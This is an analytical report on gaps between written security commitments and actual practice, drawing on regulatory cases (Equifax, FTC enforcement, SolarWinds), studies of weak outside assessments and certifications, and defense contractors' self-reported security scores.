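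TransUnion used its inventory to identify and contact the people responsible for each system. Its software checked weekly whether patches had been installed, and the company tracked each problem until someone closed it. Within two days of the alert, Experian added a firewall rule to block Struts attacks. It also hired an outside security firm, which scanned specifically for Struts on March 16 and found a vulnerable server. Experian took the server offline and began patching it.

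Both competitors took much longer to finish patching than their own policies appear to allow, unless someone approved extensions. TransUnion took 16 months. It said it had to wait for vendors to patch products with Struts built in, and that other patches required long testing. Some of the affected systems were not reachable from the internet, and the company used firewalls and other tools to protect its network in the meantime, though these took weeks to deploy.

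An auditor who counted only missed deadlines would have marked down all three companies, TransUnion most of all. But the two competitors had identified their vulnerable systems and could protect them while they waited for a patch, whereas Equifax did not know that its portal needed protecting.

This comparison covers only three companies, and the Subcommittee chose it because one of them had suffered a breach. The Subcommittee found no indication that attackers had tried to use the Struts flaw against TransUnion or Experian, so those two may have avoided a breach partly by luck. The evidence about them is also thinner, and much of it comes from their own policies, letters and briefings. For example, the Subcommittee cites Experian's written policy as evidence of its inventory, but Equifax's patching policy could have reassured a reader in the same way before the breach.

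## What other enforcement cases show about written programs

Like Equifax, GoDaddy, Illuminate Education, Marriott, Uber and Twitter were accused of ignoring their own security rules for years. The FTC brought cases against all five, each of which had made specific written commitments about security. Most of the evidence comes from the FTC's complaints, which contain allegations. The overwhelming majority of companies then settle without admitting liability, according to Adams's white paper on these settlements, *From Reasonable to Particular*.

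### Deadlines that nobody tracked

GoDaddy hosts websites for about five million customers and advertised "award-winning security." Before 2020, its policy gave staff 30 days to install a critical patch. The FTC alleged in *In the Matter of GoDaddy Inc* (2025) that the company left patching to its product teams and, until 2022, had no central way to check whether they had installed the patches. Another GoDaddy standard set the oldest operating system a server could run. In the fall of 2019, 30,000 servers in its shared hosting service ran systems too old to receive patches, and GoDaddy had no plan for them and no central record of where they were. It had also acquired many unsupported servers when it bought Host Europe Group, a European competitor.

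In September 2020, GoDaddy's inventory listed about 15,000 devices. Over the following year, the company added missing devices, bringing the total to about 450,000. An auditor could have tested every device on the 2020 list and still missed 97% of the later total.

GoDaddy's policies also required it to keep security logs for at least a year, but it kept some for only seven days and others not at all. A checker could have discovered this by asking for a log from eleven months earlier. The missing logs also made other lapses harder to find. GoDaddy had too few records to determine how an intruder got in during October 2019.

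That intruder stayed for six months. GoDaddy found out only when it hired a security firm to search its network, after someone, possibly a different intruder, knocked its home page offline in March 2020. It learned of two more break-ins, in 2021 and 2022, from customers' inquiries. In the second, the intruder returned through a file that GoDaddy had failed to remove after the first break-in. Since 2015, GoDaddy had hired testers to try to break into each part of the service only once, and those tests missed weaknesses that intruders later used. The FTC finalized its settlement with GoDaddy in May 2025, as the blogger Dissent (2025) reported in *FTC Finalizes Order with GoDaddy over Data Security Failures*.

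### Warnings that nobody acted on

Illuminate Education sells software that schools use to record attendance, grades and disabilities. In 2020 it promised two New York school authorities that it would encrypt student data and promptly fix any serious weakness it found. The FTC alleged in *In the Matter of Illuminate Education, Inc* that the company stored the data unencrypted until at least January 2022.

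In January 2020, almost two years before Illuminate's breach, an outside vendor assessed the company's security, gave it a C, and recommended fixes for problems that included weak passwords and poor control over accounts. In February 2021 the vendor found that Illuminate still had not addressed either problem. That October a newly hired director of data privacy and security noted that the company's monitoring was inadequate. Two months later an intruder logged in with the access key of an administrator who had left in April 2018, and copied the records of more than 10 million students. Illuminate noticed the intrusion after almost two weeks, when several of its websites went down.

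If a school had asked Illuminate whether it had its security assessed every year, Illuminate would have truthfully said yes. A better question would have been which of the previous year's findings were still unresolved.

Illuminate's procedure required it to notify those affected within 72 hours of determining that a breach had occurred, and some contracts promised notice within 24 or 48 hours. Most schools learned of the breach between March and July 2022, and the company identified nearly 387,000 more affected students in October 2023. Illuminate had not mapped whose data it held, so even a diligent employee would have struggled to meet the deadline. The notification rule was therefore flawed in design as well as in operation.

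The FTC announced a settlement with Illuminate in December 2025. The company did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Orders Ed Tech Firm to Secure Data After Student Data Breach* (2025). A modified order, which the FTC finalized in 2026, requires Illuminate to run a security program, delete data it does not need and publish a schedule for deleting the rest. It also forbids the company from misrepresenting how quickly it will notify schools of a breach.

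Four days after Marriott announced in November 2015 that it would buy the hotel company Starwood, Starwood disclosed a 14-month breach of its payment card data. Investigators traced the breach partly to unsupported software and a lack of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Starwood's internal policies and contracts required multi-factor authentication for remote access to sensitive systems, including those with card data, but the FTC alleged in *In the Matter of Marriott International, Inc* (2024) that Starwood did not comply.

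Marriott spent the ten months before the purchase closed reviewing Starwood's security, including the failures behind that breach, but did not discover that other intruders had been in the network since July 2014. Marriott's system detected them in September 2018, when they tried to export guest data. By then the breach covered 339 million records. Investigators found failures similar to those behind the first breach, including the missing multi-factor authentication.

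Intruders also broke into Marriott's own network between 2018 and 2020, so the acquired network does not account for all the breaches. Marriott settled with the FTC, saying it admitted no liability, and agreed to pay $52 million to 49 states and the District of Columbia. The FTC's order requires Marriott to keep an inventory of its systems and undergo an outside assessment every two years, according to NYU's *FTC's Consent Order Against Marriott* (2025).

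### A promise that outlived the system behind it

In November 2014 journalists reported that Uber employees could track riders with an internal tool called "God View." Uber responded that it had a strict policy against looking at users' data without a legitimate business reason, and that data security specialists were "closely" monitoring and auditing access "on an ongoing basis."

Uber built an automated monitoring system the next month. The FTC alleged in *In the Matter of Uber Technologies, Inc* (2018) that Uber had not designed or staffed it to cover thousands of employees. Uber stopped using it around August 2015 and began developing another. From then until May 2016, Uber did not follow up promptly on alerts about possible misuse. For about the first six months, it monitored access only to the accounts of certain high-profile users, such as its own executives, and checked access to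 ordinary riders' and drivers' data only if an employee reported a colleague. The promise remained on Uber's website throughout this time.

This looks more like a shortage of capacity than a promise made purely for show, since Uber built one system and started a second. But Uber kept telling the public that the monitoring was continuous, and someone there must have known that the company had stopped using the first system, though the complaint doesn't identify anyone who did.

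Uber was also slow to learn from its own breaches. In 2014 an intruder reached its stored data with an access key that an engineer had posted publicly on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. In 2016 intruders found another key in Uber's private code on GitHub and used it to take unencrypted files. Uber paid them $100,000 and waited about a year to tell the public or the FTC, which was already investigating its security. In 2022 a federal jury convicted Uber's former security chief of obstructing that investigation.

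### Twitter under a consent order

Of the five companies, only Twitter was already under a consent order when the alleged gap arose. Hackers had gained control of its systems at least twice, as Senator Markey's office recounts in *Letter to Federal Regulators on Twitter Whistleblower Allegations*. In 2011 the FTC ordered the company to set up a comprehensive security program and have an outsider assess the program every two years.

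In May 2022 Twitter agreed to pay $150 million to settle the government's allegation that it had violated this order. Users had given Twitter phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, and Twitter had used them to target advertising. The charge concerned what Twitter told users about their privacy. The evidence that Twitter never built the required program comes from Peiter Zatko, who ran security there from November 2020 until the company fired him in January 2022.

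In *Questions for the Record*, Zatko (2022) told senators that Twitter had known for more than ten years that it did not know where its users' data was, who could access it or how it was protected. Nobody formally measured the problem until the company created a privacy engineering team after he arrived. He wrote that several executives told him they were not surprised by the lack of progress, yet would not assign people to fix the data their own departments produced. If an employee misused user data, Twitter generally had no way to find out.

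*Protected & Sensitive Whistleblower Disclosure* (2022), which Zatko's lawyers at Whistleblower Aid filed with the government, alleges that Twitter's senior managers preferred not to know some things. When Zatko asked how many spam accounts Twitter had, the head of the responsible team answered, "we don't really know." The team told him that senior management did not want to measure the number. The filing also alleges that someone told Zatko not to send the board his written findings about security. If these allegations are true, Twitter falls between ceremony and deception, because its executives suspected a problem and avoided finding out how large it was.

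Twitter disputed Zatko's account. It told CNN, in a story that ABC 17 News carried, that outside audits filed with the FTC showed that it complied. It also said Zatko had not taken part in those audits and did not fully understand the company's duties under the order. After he testified, a spokesperson called his allegations "riddled with inconsistencies and inaccuracies" but did not identify any, according to IAPP's *Twitter whistleblower testifies before US Senate Judiciary Committee*.

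X Corp., Twitter's successor, has since asked the FTC to cancel the order that replaced the 2011 one. Its *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026) argues that everyone responsible for the earlier failures has left and that the company has never violated the new order. The petition cites an outside assessment that found no material noncompliance in the two years to May 2025. That assessment covers a later period under a new owner, so it doesn't settle whether Zatko was right about the old company.

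Zatko also told senators that one-time fines did little to change Twitter's priorities, because executives and investors treated them as exceptions that would not affect future revenue. He said the threat of losing access to a market, or of recurring fines set as a percentage of revenue, worked much better. In the deterrence model, the size of *L*, the loss if caught, therefore matters less to executives when they expect to pay it only once.

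### What the cases have in common

The table compares the five records. "Yes" means that the FTC, or Zatko in Twitter's case, described the feature. "Not alleged" means that they did not describe it, though the company may still have had it.

| | GoDaddy | Illuminate | Marriott and Starwood | Uber | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written commitment | Critical patches in 30 days; logs kept for a year | Encrypted data; notice of breaches within 72 hours | Multi-factor authentication for remote access to card data | Ongoing monitoring of staff access to users' data | Comprehensive security program under the 2011 order |
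| Alleged practice | No central tracking of patches; some logs kept for a week or not at all | Unencrypted data; most notices two to six months late | Requirement not followed at Starwood | Alerts not followed up promptly; for six months, only some accounts monitored | No knowledge of where users' data was |
| How long | At least 2018 to 2021 for patch tracking | About two years for encryption | Not stated, but investigators found it after both Starwood breaches | About nine months, after a weak first system | More than ten years |
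| Who inside knew | Not stated | Whoever received the vendor's reports; the security director knew of weak monitoring | Starwood, then Marriott through its review | Not stated | Several executives |
| How problems came to light | Website outage and customers' inquiries | Website outage | Alert about a data export | FTC investigation | Fired executive |
| No complete inventory | Yes | Yes | Not alleged | Not alleged | Yes |
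| No one checking completion | Yes | Yes | Not alleged | Yes | Yes |
| Known weaknesses left open | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Acquired or old systems | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not alleged | Yes |
| Divided responsibility | Yes | Not alleged | Not alleged | Not alleged | Yes |

Known weaknesses stayed open at all five companies. At four, nobody checked that staff completed the work, and four had trouble with acquired or old systems. Three lacked a complete inventory, and two had divided responsibility. Equifax had at least four of these five problems.

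Some of these entries are judgment calls. For example, GoDaddy counts as leaving a known weakness open because, after the 2021 break-in, it put the system the intruder had used behind a firewall but later removed that protection. Illuminate counts as having old systems because its vendor reported outdated software. All of Twitter's entries depend on Zatko's account.

The count also reflects how the FTC writes complaints. Its lawyers have a reason to look for ignored warnings, because these make it easier to argue that a company could have prevented the harm. In June 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against the laboratory company LabMD as too vague, and Adams found that the agency then began writing more specific complaints and settlements. The Uber complaint came shortly before that ruling, so the lack of any mention of an inventory may reflect the FTC's drafting more than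 Uber's practices.

Some of the failures in these complaints were missing policies rather than paper compliance, and a document review could have caught them. Uber had no written security program until about September 2014, and Illuminate had no policy on how long to keep data until March 2022. GoDaddy had no rule against the connection between services that its first intruder probably used.

### The SolarWinds case

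SolarWinds makes software for managing computer networks. In December 2020 it emerged that hackers had hidden malicious code in its updates. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what public companies tell investors, brought a similar case, suing the company and its security chief for fraud. The case did not end in a settlement with agreed duties.

Much of the SEC's case against SolarWinds concerned a "Security Statement" on the company's website, which told customers that SolarWinds enforced strong passwords and limited employees' access to what their jobs required. The SEC alleged that staff knew otherwise, citing internal messages and a presentation that described access to critical systems as inappropriate. SolarWinds denied the charges and accused the SEC of quoting employees out of context.

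In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case but let the fraud claims about the Security Statement proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and asks whether the alleged conduct would break the law. The ruling therefore established that a company may face a fraud claim over a security page written for customers, but the judge did not decide whether this page was false. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025, before trial, and said the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases.

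The dispute over context matters for the FTC cases too. An email about a weak password proves that someone broke the rule at least once, but not how often. To judge the control, a reader needs to know how many accounts there were and how many broke the rule. The GoDaddy complaint gives some figures of this kind. For instance, more than a third of the 254 servers that connected the company's services ran software with known vulnerabilities. The Uber complaint does not give the share of alerts that staff ignored.

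### Why failures alone cannot identify the causes of failure

Even if every allegation were true, these cases would not show which features make a breach more likely. Most came to the FTC's attention because something had gone wrong, so companies with no breach seldom appear among them, whether they have an excellent inventory or none.

A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose a regulator has brought 50 cases after breaches, and 40 of the companies had no inventory. That seems to show that a missing inventory is dangerous. But at least three different situations could produce the same 50 cases:

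- **The missing inventory makes no difference.** Of 1,000 companies, 800 have no inventory and 200 have one. Intruders breach 5% of each group, which gives 40 companies without an inventory and 10 with one.
- **The missing inventory makes a large difference.** Only 400 of the 1,000 companies have no inventory, and 40 of them suffer a breach, or 10%. Of the 600 with an inventory, 10 do, or 1.7%. Lacking an inventory goes with six times the risk.
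- **The regulator's choices create the pattern.** Half the companies have no inventory, and intruders breach 40 companies in each half. The regulator sues all 40 without an inventory, because negligence is easy to prove, but only 10 of the others.

To tell which situation is real, an investigator would need to know how common missing inventories are among companies the regulator never sued, and the 50 case files don't contain that information. The Senate's comparison of Equifax with TransUnion and Experian is valuable because it includes two such companies, but two are far too few to estimate a rate.

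The five cases support some conclusions that don't depend on how common such failures are. Illuminate's record, if accurate, shows that a company can leave problems unfixed after an outside assessment finds them. GoDaddy's shows that a large technology company can lose track of most of its devices. Each case suggests an easy test that a checker could run elsewhere, such as comparing the list of active accounts with the list of current employees.

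Fazlioglu (2018), in *What FTC Enforcement Actions Teach Us About the Makings of Reasonable Privacy*, examined 50 FTC privacy and security cases and inferred from each failure what a company should do. In one case, the review site Yelp screened out children under 13 on its website, but its app accepted users who gave an age under 13. Fazlioglu concludes that companies should test their controls to confirm that they work. This is sensible advice and a good guide to what the FTC considers inadequate, but the cases don't show how much testing reduces failures. That would require comparing failure rates among companies that test their controls and companies that don't.

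## What outside assessors and certifiers missed

Companies often rely on outsiders to test their controls. Illuminate Education's outside assessor reported weak passwords, but the company did not fix the problem. Other assessors and certifiers have approved programs with serious failures.

### Google and Facebook

Google in 2011 and Facebook in 2012 settled FTC privacy cases by accepting 20-year consent orders. Each company had to set up a "comprehensive privacy program" and have an outsider assess it every two years. FTC officials expected a lot from these assessments. David Vladeck, who ran the agency's consumer protection bureau, said auditors would make sure the companies kept the promises in their privacy policies. A colleague said a single audit might take six months.

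Gray read the redacted versions that the public can see and found that Google's assessor had evaluated seven points:

1. Google has a written, comprehensive privacy program.
2. Specific employees work on the program.
3. Google has a process for assessing privacy risks and acts to reduce them.
4. Google has procedures for addressing the risks it identifies.
5. Google monitors how effective the program is.
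6. Google has contracts with outside companies that are capable of protecting privacy.
7. Google evaluates and adjusts the program when its business changes.

The third and fourth points are nearly the same. A company could satisfy all seven and still break a specific promise to its users. The assessor accepted evidence such as a published privacy policy, training for some employees, and a form for managers to complete when a privacy issue came up. Gray acknowledges that a program like this might be enough for a small startup, but Google had 30,000 employees and offices in 40 countries.

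Gray objects that Google's assessment was circular. Google's management picked the criteria for judging its own program, and the assessor then certified that the controls were effective "based upon" the program described in management's assertion. Facebook's assessor was supposed to explain why the controls suited a company of Facebook's size and complexity. Gray quotes the assessor's answer, which repeats the wording of the order and adds that Facebook's management had developed the criteria with those factors in mind.

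Google's assessor reported testing every control on management's list, with samples where appropriate, so the assessments were not purely circular. But Gray points out that a "test" in auditing can consist of asking employees whether management's statement is true. An assessor could have avoided the circularity by starting with, for example, a list of everything Google had publicly promised about privacy or a map of where users' data went. Gray saw no sign of either in the redacted assessments.

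Google's first assessment covered a period in which, according to the FTC, the company misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. Google paid $22.5 million in 2012 to settle that charge. The public version of the assessment does not mention it, though the redacted parts might.

Facebook's best-known privacy failure also happened while it was under its 2012 order. In 2014 a researcher's quiz app collected data on up to 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never installed it, and the researcher passed data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Facebook learned of this from a newspaper in December 2015 and then accepted written assurances that the recipients had deleted the data. Its assessor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, concluded that Facebook's privacy controls had operated effectively throughout the two years to February 2017. Most of the data had been transferred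 before those two years began, but Facebook discovered the transfer and accepted the assurances during them. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle allegations that it had violated the order.

Ireland's data protection regulator reviewed Facebook in more detail in 2011 and 2012 and found much more. Gray notes that it required 45 specific changes. The regulator was applying European law, so some of those changes may have had no basis in the FTC's order.

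Weak assessments matter more when fines are too small to change behavior. Hoofnagle (2016), in *Assessing the Federal Trade Commission's Privacy Assessments*, cites a French fine of €150,000 against Google and argues that regulators therefore depend on monitoring. Regulators in other countries also rely on the FTC's monitoring. Yet Hoofnagle writes that many people in the policy world wrongly believe an assessment is as rigorous as a formal audit.

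A weak assessment could even protect the company. When the FTC accused the identity-protection firm LifeLock in 2015 of violating an order, Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen dissented, arguing that the agency should not fault a company's data security if an outside assessor had approved it. The FTC has sometimes challenged the assessments themselves, as in 2017, when it accused Upromise, a college-savings company, of submitting assessments that were too narrow.

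### The FTC's changes in 2019

The FTC rewrote its standard data security order after losing the LabMD case over vague wording. It used the new terms in seven settlements in 2019, including the one with Equifax.

The new orders specify safeguards, such as encryption, access controls or a patch management system, that address the failures in each complaint. An assessor can check whether a database is encrypted much more easily than whether a program is "reasonably designed."

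Under the new orders, assessors must follow the Equifax settlement's rules on sampling, interviews and evidence. They must also keep their working papers, and they can't cite certain legal privileges to withhold them from the FTC. The agency can therefore see whether an assessor checked patching by scanning servers or by asking a manager. It also reconsiders its approval of each assessor every two years. The company still chooses and pays the assessor, and experiments in other fields suggest that this affects what auditors report, but a lenient assessor now risks losing the FTC's approval.

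Finally, a senior officer must certify every year that the company is complying with the order. The FTC expects this to make executives gather detailed information about security. Equifax's chief information officer had considered patching a job for someone six levels below him, and an executive who must sign a certificate has a reason to ask about it. But the executive may rely on the same kind of clean scans that misled Equifax's security chief.

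There is little evidence on whether the changes worked. In announcing them, the FTC cited a study that found a 35% lower probability of breaches at companies whose security chief was in top management and had access to the board. The sentence the FTC quotes from the study is about IT executives in general and reported breaches. The study also predates the new orders, so it does not test them.

Facebook's 2019 settlement, a privacy order with similar terms, provides a partial test. It addressed Gray's objection by requiring the assessor to gather and check facts independently instead of relying mainly on management's assertions. In May 2023 the FTC said the new assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in the privacy program. It alleged that the company, by then called Meta, had not fully complied with the order, and proposed barring it from profiting from the data of users under 18. Meta called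 this "a political stunt" and went to court to stop it.

If the FTC described the assessor's findings accurately, the new kind of assessment reported problems that the old kind had not. But this is only one company, and the FTC was watching it unusually closely. At Twitter's successor, X, an assessor working under a revised order found no material noncompliance, which could mean either that the program was sound or that the assessment was weak. Comparing the share of critical assessments before and after 2019 would help, but the public usually sees redacted versions at best. Some older orders did not require companies to send the FTC every assessment after the first.

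### Tests of payment-card scanners

Researchers can measure what a certifier misses if they already know which flaws exist. For *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2020), Rahaman, Wang and Yao built an online store with 35 deliberate security flaws and paid commercial scanners to certify it.

Merchants that take card payments must follow a security standard set by a council of the major card brands. They fill out a questionnaire about their own security and have an outside company scan their website every quarter. Merchants with more than a million transactions a year may also need an on-site audit, but most merchants are smaller and need only the questionnaire and the scan.

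A scanner working from outside could in principle detect 29 of the 35 flaws, and the standard required merchants to fix 26 of those 29. The researchers first had each scanner examine the site with every flaw in place. They then made only the fixes that scanner required and ordered another scan, repeating this until the site passed, and counted the flaws that remained. All six scanners certified a site that still had serious flaws.

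| Scanner | Approved by the council | Price | Flaws found, of 29 | Flaws left when certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 (same technology) | Yes | $2,995 and $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |
| 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |

None of the scanners detected that the store sent customers' login details over an unencrypted connection. They also all missed the two login forms that let an attacker enter database commands. Such flaws are hard to detect from outside. The researchers also tried four general-purpose website scanners, which found only one of the two forms.

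Scanners also excused some flaws they had detected. All six found that the store's database was open to the internet, an automatic failure under the council's guidelines, but only two required a fix. Better technology would not have helped, since the scanners already had the information. A merchant shopping for a certificate may well prefer a scanner that demands less work.

Price did not reliably indicate rigor. The most expensive service used the same technology as one costing a sixth as much, and both left more flaws in place than the $250 scanner did. Council approval did not guarantee rigor either, although vendors must pass an evaluation on a test website to get it. Even the strictest scanner reported a flaw that did not exist, and the researchers had to change working code to get the certificate.

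All six scanners missed both vulnerable login forms, so the chance of detection in the deterrence model was zero, and scanning every day instead of every quarter would have made no difference.

To see whether real stores had similar problems, Rahaman and colleagues ran 17 harmless tests on 1,203 websites that accepted cards in May 2019. Of these sites, 86% had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them from certification, and 43% had two or more. When the researchers checked 100 randomly chosen sites by hand, they found only one false alarm.

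The 86% covers flaws of very different severity. The most common, on 63% of sites, was a failure to verify that code loaded from other websites had not been altered, which an attacker could exploit only by first tampering with that code. More dangerous flaws were rarer. Sensitive information travelled unencrypted on 14% of sites, and 5% left their database's connection open to the internet. None had a database with the default password.

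The researchers also assumed, without confirming it, that most of these sites had passed a scan, because banks require it. Some merchants may never have submitted a report, and others may have changed their websites since the last scan. The experiment with the artificial store is therefore stronger evidence about certifiers than the survey of live sites.

### The allegations against Delve

In 2026 an anonymous blogger accused Delve, a startup that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates, of arranging reports for which nobody had done real testing. Delve denies the accusation.

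Two MIT dropouts founded Delve in 2023. It promised to use AI to make companies compliant in days, and investors valued it at $300 million, according to Inc. In December 2025, hundreds of its clients received an anonymous email saying that Delve had left a spreadsheet of links to their confidential audit reports open to the public, and that the reports were fraudulent. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, told clients that someone had shared the document by mistake, that it linked to draft reports, and that their final reports were valid.

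The detailed allegations come from *Delve* (deepdelver, 2026), a post by someone who claims to work for one of those clients. That person and employees of other clients analyzed 494 leaked SOC 2 reports. In 493 of them, the section where each company is supposed to describe its own systems contained the same sentence about endpoint security. Some drafts contained the auditor's tests and conclusions before the client had filled in a description of its business.

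Of the 494, 259 were Type 2 reports. According to deepdelver, all 259 had the same test results. Each stated that the auditor could not test how the company deletes a departing customer's data, because no customer had left. Each also reported no security incidents, in a sentence missing the same word, and no significant changes in key personnel.

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* says that Delve does not issue reports. By its account, Delve supplies a draft, then independent, licensed auditors test the controls and write the final version. Delve also says it expects overlap because companies adopt the same controls from the same standards and its templates come from the auditors.

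This explains why the lists of controls and the descriptions of tests look alike, but it doesn't explain identical results as well. If each company independently had a 90% chance of losing no customers during its audit period, the chance that all 259 lost none would be 0.9 to the power of 259, or about one in 700 billion. Even with a 99% chance for each company, it would be only about 7%. The results in the leaked files were therefore almost certainly template text rather than observations.

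Template text in a draft report is misleading only if the auditor signs it unchanged instead of replacing it after testing. To find out whether that happened, an investigator would need to compare the drafts with the signed reports and ask the auditors for their working papers. The FTC can now demand such papers from assessors under its orders, but a customer who receives a SOC 2 report usually cannot.

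The post also describes how a client can end up taking part in paper compliance. The platform supplied ready-made board minutes, a list of ten risks and accounts of three security incidents, which clients could accept with a click. Delve says these were templates for customers to revise. The author's company adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate, because it had no time to rewrite them. It also published a web page listing a penetration test and data-recovery exercises that it had never carried out.

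Some of the company's potential customers accepted its SOC 2 report without reading it. Others learned more than the report showed by asking to see the penetration test or the latest risk assessment. The company could not answer them honestly without endangering the sale, and it lost several deals.

Delve later offered all customers free repeat audits and penetration tests but continued to deny faking evidence. By early April, Kaushik had acknowledged in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to." Delve was dropping audit firms that did not meet its standards and halting any automation that touched the audit process. But Kaushik alleged that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretenses, stolen internal data and used it for a smear campaign built on fabrications and selected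 screenshots. Y Combinator, the startup investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its program, which one of the founders described as "parting ways," according to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper.

Even if Kaushik's account of the theft is true, the leaked reports could still be accurate. But the promised changes do not prove the allegations, because a company under this much suspicion might offer repeat audits even if the first ones were sound.

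A worthless report would not prove that a client's security was bad. Scape, a Delve customer, made this point in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026), writing that its controls existed independently of Delve and that the question was whether Delve had properly verified them. Scape may be right about its controls, but its statement is a self-attestation, which is what customers had wanted the SOC 2 report to replace.

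### Breaches at companies with certificates

Two security incidents soon drew more attention to Delve's customers. The first was at LiteLLM, whose software gives developers a single connection to more than 100 AI models. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM's software package, designed to steal passwords and access keys. TechInformed reports that LiteLLM advertised SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certification, and that TechCrunch had identified Delve as the company behind LiteLLM's earlier certification work.

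LiteLLM traced the breach to Trivy, a security scanner it ran while building its software. Attackers had tampered with Trivy. LiteLLM had not locked Trivy to a specific version, and it stored long-lived credentials for publishing new releases where the compromised scanner could reach them. The company said the malicious packages were available for about 40 minutes. It later said it would seek new certification through Vanta, a competitor of Delve, and find independent auditors.

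The second incident became public in April, when the web-hosting company Vercel disclosed that a hacker had stolen some of its customers' data. According to SiliconANGLE's *Developer tooling provider Vercel discloses breach that exposed some users' data* (2026), the breach began at Context AI, a maker of software that automates business tasks and reportedly another Delve customer. About 22 months passed between the first compromise and Vercel's disclosure, according to Trend Micro.

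Neither breach shows that a certificate was false. A company can perform every control in its SOC 2 report and still suffer a breach if there is a means-ends gap or the attacker enters through a system outside the report's scope. The intrusion may also begin before or after the period the auditor examined, which matters for Context AI if the compromise really lasted 22 months.

A breach makes it somewhat more likely that a company's certificate is false. For example, if 200 of 1,000 certified companies hold false certificates, and intruders breach 8% of those 200 and 4% of the other 800, there will be 16 breaches in the first group and 32 in the second. A breached company would then have a one-in-three chance of holding a false certificate, up from one in five, but most breached companies would still hold honest ones.

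Comparing what a report says about a control with what the company was doing at the time would provide better evidence. If LiteLLM's report stated that staff regularly replaced the credentials for publishing releases, and the auditor claimed to have checked this, then a credential left unchanged throughout the audit period would contradict the report. If the report did not cover those credentials, the breach would show a gap in its scope. The same comparison can expose a false certificate at a company that has never had a breach.

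## Self-reported scores compared with verified ones

US defense contractors score their own security and file the score with the government. If an outsider later scores the same company by the same rules, the difference between the two scores shows how far off the self-report was. Such direct comparisons are rare. The nearest substitutes are audits of many organizations for compliance with the same legal duty, like those the US health department carried out in 2016 and 2017, and cases where two checkers examine the same companies, as in New York City. How much any of these findings apply to ordinary organizations depends on how the checkers chose whom to examine.

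### How defense contractors score themselves

Companies that handle certain sensitive but unclassified military information must meet 110 security requirements in a federal standard, NIST SP 800-171. Under the scoring method in the Department of Defense's *NIST Requirement Notice*, every contractor starts at 110 points. For each unmet requirement, it loses five points if the lapse could let an intruder exploit much of the network or steal data, three if the effect is confined, and one if it is limited or indirect.

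Suppose a contractor does not control USB drives and other removable media (five points), does not encrypt sensitive data on mobile devices (three), and reassigns old usernames too soon (one). Its score is

110 − 5 − 3 − 1 = 101

The contractor is also introducing multi-factor authentication, which already covers administrators and people who log in remotely, but only some of the other staff. The employee who fills in the form might count it as done, but the rules deduct three points, so the correct score is 98.

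That requirement and one on encryption are the only two that earn partial credit. Any other control that is only partly finished or planned counts as unmet. But a "temporary deficiency" that the company is working to fix counts as met. The method sets no standard limit on how long such a deficiency may last, so two honest people could score the same network a few points apart.

A contractor that fails 22 of the five-point requirements scores zero even if it meets the other 88, because the score is not a percentage of requirements met. A contractor that has only a security plan scores −203, the minimum.

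The department assigns "Low" confidence to a self-assessment, in which the contractor reviews its own security plan. For "Medium" confidence, government staff read the plan. For "High" confidence, they also examine evidence such as recent scans and inventories, and ask for demonstrations. They do not need access to the network, so even a "High" assessment does not include direct testing.

A contractor must submit its own score before a High assessment begins, so each company assessed this way ends up with two scores. Publishing both would show how much contractors overrate themselves, at least among the companies the department chose to examine.

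### MORSECORP's two scores

In January 2021 MORSECORP, a contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, reported a score of 104. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the number until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed the company. These dates and figures come from the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, which announced a settlement in March 2025 under the False Claims Act, a law against billing the government falsely. MORSECORP admitted the facts as part of the settlement.

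A score of 104 means the company had deducted six points, while −142 means deductions of 252 points out of a possible 313. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2025) reports that the outside audit found 78% of the required measures missing, or about 86 of the 110.

Differences of interpretation might account for a few points, but not 246. The network could have changed in the 18 months between the two scores, but MORSECORP admitted that from January 2018 to February 2023 it had not fully implemented the requirements. It also admitted that for three years, until the month it reported its score, it lacked even a consolidated written plan for each of its systems, which a self-assessment is supposed to start from.

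The admitted facts don't show whether anyone at MORSECORP believed the score of 104 when the company filed it. In July 2022 the company was told that an outside assessment had produced a lower score, but it left the 104 in place for 11 months. According to Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025), this was the first False Claims Act settlement based on a contractor's failure to update its score promptly after a lower outside assessment. The settlement gives contractors a reason to correct inaccurate scores quickly, but it may also discourage those who suspect a bad result from commissioning an assessment.

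A whistleblower brought the case and received $851,000 of the settlement. The government looked at MORSECORP because someone had accused it, so its gap of 246 points, out of a possible 313, is no guide to the average contractor. The case does show that a self-score can be almost entirely wrong for more than two years without the government correcting it. Foley & Lardner note that the settlement does not indicate any breach, so this failure came to light differently from most of those in the FTC's cases.

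### Georgia Tech's disputed score

In December 2020 Georgia Tech and the corporation that handles its research contracts reported a score of 98. The government later sued, alleging that the score was presented as covering the whole campus, although Georgia Tech had no campus-wide computer system. It also alleged that the score was for a "fictitious" environment that matched no system handling the defense data. According to the Department of Justice's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000*, the government further alleged that a laboratory doing sensitive cyber-defense research had failed to install, update or run antivirus tools until December 2021.

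The research corporation settled in September 2025. In the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, it "strictly denies" the allegations, and no court ruled on them. The school said the government had mischaracterized its commitment to cybersecurity, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia Tech settles federal lawsuit after alleged cybersecurity violations* (2025).

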